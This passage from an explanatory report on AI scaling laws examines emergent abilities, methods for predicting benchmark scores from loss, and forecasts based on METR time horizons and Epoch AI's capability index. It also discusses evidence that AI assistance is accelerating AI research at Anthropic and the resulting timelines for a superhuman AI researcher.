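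Some tasks are also impossible in principle for a small model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Wei and colleagues had suggested something similar for reasoning that takes many steps in sequence. The retrieval problem is a clear counterexample to the idea that every jump is an artefact, but it is artificial and doesn't show how many jumps in real language models have the same cause. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump survives changes to the scoring rule, the selection of questions and the prompt, and if someone can identify a mechanism behind it.

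A forecaster doesn't have to settle all of this dispute. Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out that the score people care about is often all-or-nothing. For example, a program that is 95% correct may not run. To predict such a score, a forecaster needs a quantity that improves smoothly in small models, and that researchers can measure before the large model exists and know how to convert into that score.

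Arithmetic meets these conditions unusually well, because every question has one right answer and researchers can generate as many questions as they like. Partial credit is much harder to give for finding a flaw in software, where there may be many good answers and no token-by-token key. Converting per-token accuracy into whole-answer accuracy can also magnify small errors. For an answer of 100 tokens, 99% accuracy on each token gives a perfect answer 37% of the time, and 99.9% gives one 90% of the time. A forecaster would have to know which per-token accuracy to expect. The calculation also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation.

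Their reanalysis also rescored outputs from models in which others had already found a jump, which is easier than choosing the right smooth measure in advance. Wei and colleagues had a smooth measure for their six tasks, the loss on the right answers, but said that it did not let them predict where the scores would rise sharply.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues used their quantization model to show how sudden abilities and a smooth loss curve can both be real. In this model, a network learns discrete skills in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the $k$-th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills still does badly on predictions that need the remaining ones, and the total share of those predictions is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up the same number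 of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the network's size, so the reducible loss falls as a power law in size with exponent $\alpha$.

These formulas imply that learning the $n$-th skill removes only about $\alpha/n$ of the reducible loss. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth skill removes 0.4%. A network could therefore go from complete failure to complete success at a skill without visibly changing the loss curve.

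Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to test the idea. Each of its 500 subtasks was to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. On any one subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times, so the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

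The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for a series of language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. Some tokens became easy to predict at one particular model size, but most improved at several sizes. They interpret this as a sign that most predictions draw on many skills. That may be right, but a theory without discrete skills could also explain gradual improvement.

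If the model is correct, a forecast of loss is also a forecast of how many skills a network will have learned, but not which ones. The model implies that networks learn more common skills first, because a skill that is half as common in the data needs twice as much data to learn. To use this order, someone would have to know how often a skill is useful in the training text before any network had learned it, and which skills a practical task requires.

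### Predicting task scores in advance

Researchers usually forecast a task score in two steps. They fit a power law from compute to loss, then a second curve from loss to the score. Snell, Wallace and colleagues report that such predictions can be very accurate once existing models score above chance, and that OpenAI has made them for models with 1,000 times as much compute as the models used to make the forecast. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, a medical review, adds that OpenAI could predict results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but not on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection of tasks on which larger models tend to do worse.

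If every existing model is at chance, the second curve is flat and gives the forecaster nothing to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to get around this with finetuning, which means extra training on examples of the task. They described each score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - \text{loss},\, 0) + B,$$

where $B$ is the score at chance, $E$ is the loss at which the score takes off and $A$ is how steeply it rises afterwards. Finetuning moved the take-off point to weaker models, and more examples moved it further. They fitted a curve to this shift, as a power law in the logarithm of the number of examples, and followed it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a prediction of when an ordinary model, with no finetuning, will begin to succeed.

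They made the fits with partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted take-off point was within 0.1 nats of the true one (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). They then dropped the more capable versions from the fit to see how early a prediction could succeed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead, in training compute |
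|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These are the most favourable figures. On GSM8K, one attempt between two successful ones narrowly missed the 0.1-nat target.

That target is also looser than it sounds, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a further experiment, Snell, Wallace and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that scores would start to rise sharply once the loss fell by about another 0.15 nats. According to the scaling law for LLaMA 2, that would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many,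 with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because they did not have a larger model trained on the same data.

Even when models score above chance, their scores often do not follow loss in a neat way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation of the scores, in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A predictable trend on one benchmark therefore gives a forecaster little reason to assume that the next benchmark will show the same pattern.

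In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues describe a more encouraging result by other researchers. Models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), provided that their pretraining data are the same. This condition is hard to meet because developers keep changing their data. In the finetuning study, Snell, Wallace and colleagues compared two series of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, that differed only in their training text. They measured the loss of both on the same separate collection of web text, and V2 began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than V1. In Lee's theory, a change of data can alter the slope of the loss curve, and here it also altered how loss related to ability.

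Training after pretraining adds another difficulty. Lourie and colleagues note that task scores depend on several stages of training, each with its own settings to tune. One stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* links it to a shift from carrying out procedures to planning strategically. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities without changing the loss recorded at the end of pretraining. A curve fitted to models without this training could therefore put the arrival of an ability too late, even if the forecast of pretraining loss was exactly right.

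## How scaling results are used and questioned in AI forecasting

Laboratories extrapolate scaling trends to decide whether to fund their next training run, and forecasters do so to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. Forecasters rarely use Lee's theory. Most public forecasts start from a measured trend, so they would be the same even if Bahri and colleagues' explanation of that trend were wrong.

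### Planning a large training run

Sheng Zha, an Amazon researcher, writes in *Research Problems in Pretraining* (2026) that each design choice in pretraining takes millions of dollars in compute and months of chip time. Zha adds that loss curves follow remarkably clean power laws, but that practitioners still rely largely on intuition.

Anthropic's Science of Scaling team tries to make predictions from scaling results more reliable. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the work in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, a write-up of a 2026 conference interview. The team passes its most useful results to the people who decide on big training runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. Moskovitz stresses how little one experiment can establish, because too many things change at once and controlled comparisons are hard to run. The learning-rate errors that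 Everett and colleagues studied, which barely show in small models, are a good example. Lee also works at Anthropic, but he doesn't appear in the interview, and nothing in it connects the team's methods to his papers.

Anthropic also forecasts how future models will score. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated the company between August and October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave METR access to its forecasts of a future model's metrics, along with data on pretraining and reinforcement learning. The company keeps most data of this kind confidential, so outsiders can't check how accurate such forecasts are.

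### From compute to dates

To turn a loss curve into a date, a forecaster needs a rule for how low the loss must fall before a model can do a given job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, proposed such a rule in 2023 and called the method the Direct Approach. Imagine a perfect judge who reads a text token by token and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. When a person wrote it, the evidence that the judge gains per token is, on average, equal to the model's reducible loss. The number of tokens the judge needs is therefore roughly

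$$n \approx \frac{\ln(\text{odds})}{L - L_\infty},$$

where the odds express how sure the judge wants to be. At odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 46 tokens if the reducible loss is 0.1 nats, and about 460 if it is 0.01.

The forecaster then chooses a length that matches the job, such as the length of a scientific paper. If the judge can't tell the model's text from a person's over that length, the model can presumably write the paper. The forecaster uses a scaling law to convert the required loss into training compute, and projections of spending, chips and algorithms to estimate a date. Epoch AI allowed for human judges being slower than a perfect one. It treated the result as an upper bound, since a model might do the job without imitating people so closely.

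The method used the curve from the Chinchilla study, so it shares Lee's kind of reasoning but doesn't depend on his explanation. Its weakest point is the irreducible loss, $L_\infty$. With a perfect judge, a paper of 5,000 tokens would require a reducible loss of about 0.001 nats, and nobody can estimate $L_\infty$ nearly that precisely. The method is also dated, because much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which a curve of pretraining loss leaves out. Faster progress is consistent with an upper bound but makes the bound less useful for choosing a date.

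The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built a newer compute-based model to forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the original version relied on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. The forecasters chose the horizon that such an AI would need, estimated the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) required to reach it, and projected when a company would have that much. This again resembles Lee's reasoning, but its inputs are task results rather than his loss laws.

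The forecasters saw "huge weaknesses" in this approach. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially with effective compute, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. The inputs also change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the horizons METR measures had begun doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. In August the group added an anchor it preferred, which extrapolates how much AI already speeds up software engineers.

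Jared Kaplan wrote the 2021 theory with Lee and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) argues more broadly that because pretraining loss follows precise trends over many orders of magnitude, those trends will probably continue for a long time. He adds that reinforcement learning has its own scaling laws, citing Andy Jones's work on the board game Hex, where playing strength rose in straight lines as training grew. He also cites METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continues, he expects models to move from tasks that take minutes or hours to tasks that take weeks, months or years, and large groups of models eventually to do the work of whole organisations.

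He thinks the remaining ingredients may be relatively simple. Models need knowledge of the organisation they work in, memory for long tasks, and better training signals for tasks without a clear right answer. He gives no date for human-level AI in the talk and concedes that the details of how it will arrive are very hard to predict.

In the talk, Kaplan relies on his own earlier measurements and doesn't mention the theory he wrote with Lee. That theory would support only the first step. The seven-month doubling is a separate observation about tasks that doesn't follow from any loss law, so it could slow even if pretraining loss kept falling exactly as predicted.

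### Extrapolating measured ability

Many current forecasts extend a trend in test results instead of using loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models from different years can be compared. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the index scores of record-setting models by release date, without using a scaling law. Scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and by 6 points a year for earlier models without reasoning training.

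In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. Anthropic had released the model two days earlier. The following comparison extends the two lines to the release date.

| Trend extended to 9 November 2026 | Expected score | Shortfall against 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning training | About 146 | 28 points |
| Reasoning models | About 168 | 6 points |

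The score was six points above the trend line, or about five months of progress at the recent rate, and the line would not have reached 174 until April 2027. The score was still just about within Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-setting model, which ran up to about 174 when the score came out. Progress had seemed slower than the trend in the preceding months. Between June and the end of August, no model in the data beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, although the line had risen to 165. A single score six points above the line is thus weak evidence of a new trend. Epoch AI also recalculates the index as results come in (Gemini 3 Pro's score differs by about a point between two versions), so a small part of the gap may come from changes in the scale.

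METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes 50% of the time. Early in 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, noted that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own median forecast to 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative.

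*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. A horizon of five hours in November 2025 would grow to 16 hours a year later at the long-run doubling time of seven months, and to about 35 hours at the more recent doubling time of 131 days. A forecaster who used the recent trend would have come close.

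A forecast based on that lesson would have been wrong a year earlier. Arguments for very fast progress had implied that horizons could have reached eight hours by August 2025. That month, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress on this measure had been only about 50% faster than the historical rate. Several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not brought very large jumps.

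### Algorithms, data and changes of recipe

A trend line through test scores reflects the combined effect of everything developers changed over the period: more compute, better algorithms, better data and new kinds of training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates two of these by treating effective compute as training compute times "compute multipliers". A new algorithm that halves the compute needed for the same result has a multiplier of 2.

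Forecasters can extend a trend in the total without predicting each of its parts, but they have to assume that any changes in the parts' growth rates cancel out. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress unless automated research made up for it.

A change in training method causes a more serious problem, because a scaling law fitted to one method may not hold for another. The 28-point shortfall in the table shows how large the resulting error can be. Epoch AI found that growth in the index accelerated by 90% from April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons by 40% from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 without reasoning training, scored 137.6 on the index, below the 142.7 that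 OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 had scored two months earlier.

Kaplan would answer that reinforcement learning scales predictably too. A laboratory can use that predictability once it has measured the new scaling curve, but a forecaster in 2023 had no such curve for language models and could not have known when developers would start scaling up reinforcement learning.

### What test-time compute does to the forecast

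Training compute alone is also a poor guide to ability when a model can use so much computation on each answer. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 led another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. The model averaged 45 minutes per task and generated 275 million tokens, almost four times as many as the median competitor. At the listed price of $40 per million, those tokens alone would cost $11,000.

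A single score is therefore incomplete without the budget used to get it, because the same model would do worse on a smaller one. A forecast that doesn't state a budget could be right for one user and wrong for another. Moskovitz cites a remedy from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who plots results against the cost of answering. Such a plot can show that a larger model is cheaper because it reaches an equally good answer in far fewer tokens. This fits Lee and Snell's experiments, in which extra attempts could replace a larger model on easier questions but not on the hardest ones.

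Snell, Lee and their co-authors ended that paper by suggesting a future with less computation spent on pretraining and more on inference. The shift is plain in how people use the models, but that isn't enough to confirm the prediction, because a company can spend more on inference and pretraining at the same time. Reinforcement learning now takes a share as well. Confirming the prediction would require several years of data on the split between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, which token counts and prices for one model can't provide.

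The abstract of an MIT CSAIL talk by a Stanford researcher, *A few investigations into the future of LLM scaling*, raises a related doubt. It says that large base models, before any further training, no longer showed the jumps in benchmark scores they once had, and that it was unclear whether inference compute would be enough for future gains. Scores have kept rising since reasoning models appeared, so the doubt has not been borne out for overall ability, but it is still a good reason not to credit pretraining with all of the rise.

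### Tests that run out of hard questions

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because few of METR's tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. METR (2026) described even its expanded task collection as nearly saturated. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) switched to the expanded collection, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

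In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early exponential growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this easy stretch. If so, extrapolating that growth would make later progress look too easy, though horizons have in fact grown faster since then.

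METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, with uneven results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest index scores.

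These failures matter because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A trend measured mostly on such tasks may overstate progress on other tasks. The other tasks may also follow the same trend later, since Kaplan had said developers were already working on better training signals for "fuzzy tasks."

### AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolation can also underestimate progress if AI begins to improve its own development. The main public evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about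 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. She supposes that training compute and compute multipliers each contributed half of past progress, measured in logarithms. If compute keeps its old pace, multipliers have to grow three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments, and if the two matter equally, output grows only as the square root of labour, so a threefold gain requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

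A direct experiment gives a smaller estimate for a narrower comparison. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models are 7.5 points apart on Epoch AI's index. The experiment was a pilot with one task, and because it compared two AI models, it didn't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

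METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. None of the quantities they extrapolate comes from Lee's papers.

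| Quantity or method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

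The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence, most of it from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts. METR's own estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could see an unchanged trend with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos models. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check part of the case.

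The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In August 2026, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 times, which they inferred from METR's report three months later. The February date depends on that inference. If the true acceleration is closer to the 1.4 that METR gets when it includes other laboratories' models, the same method would select slower runs and give a later date.
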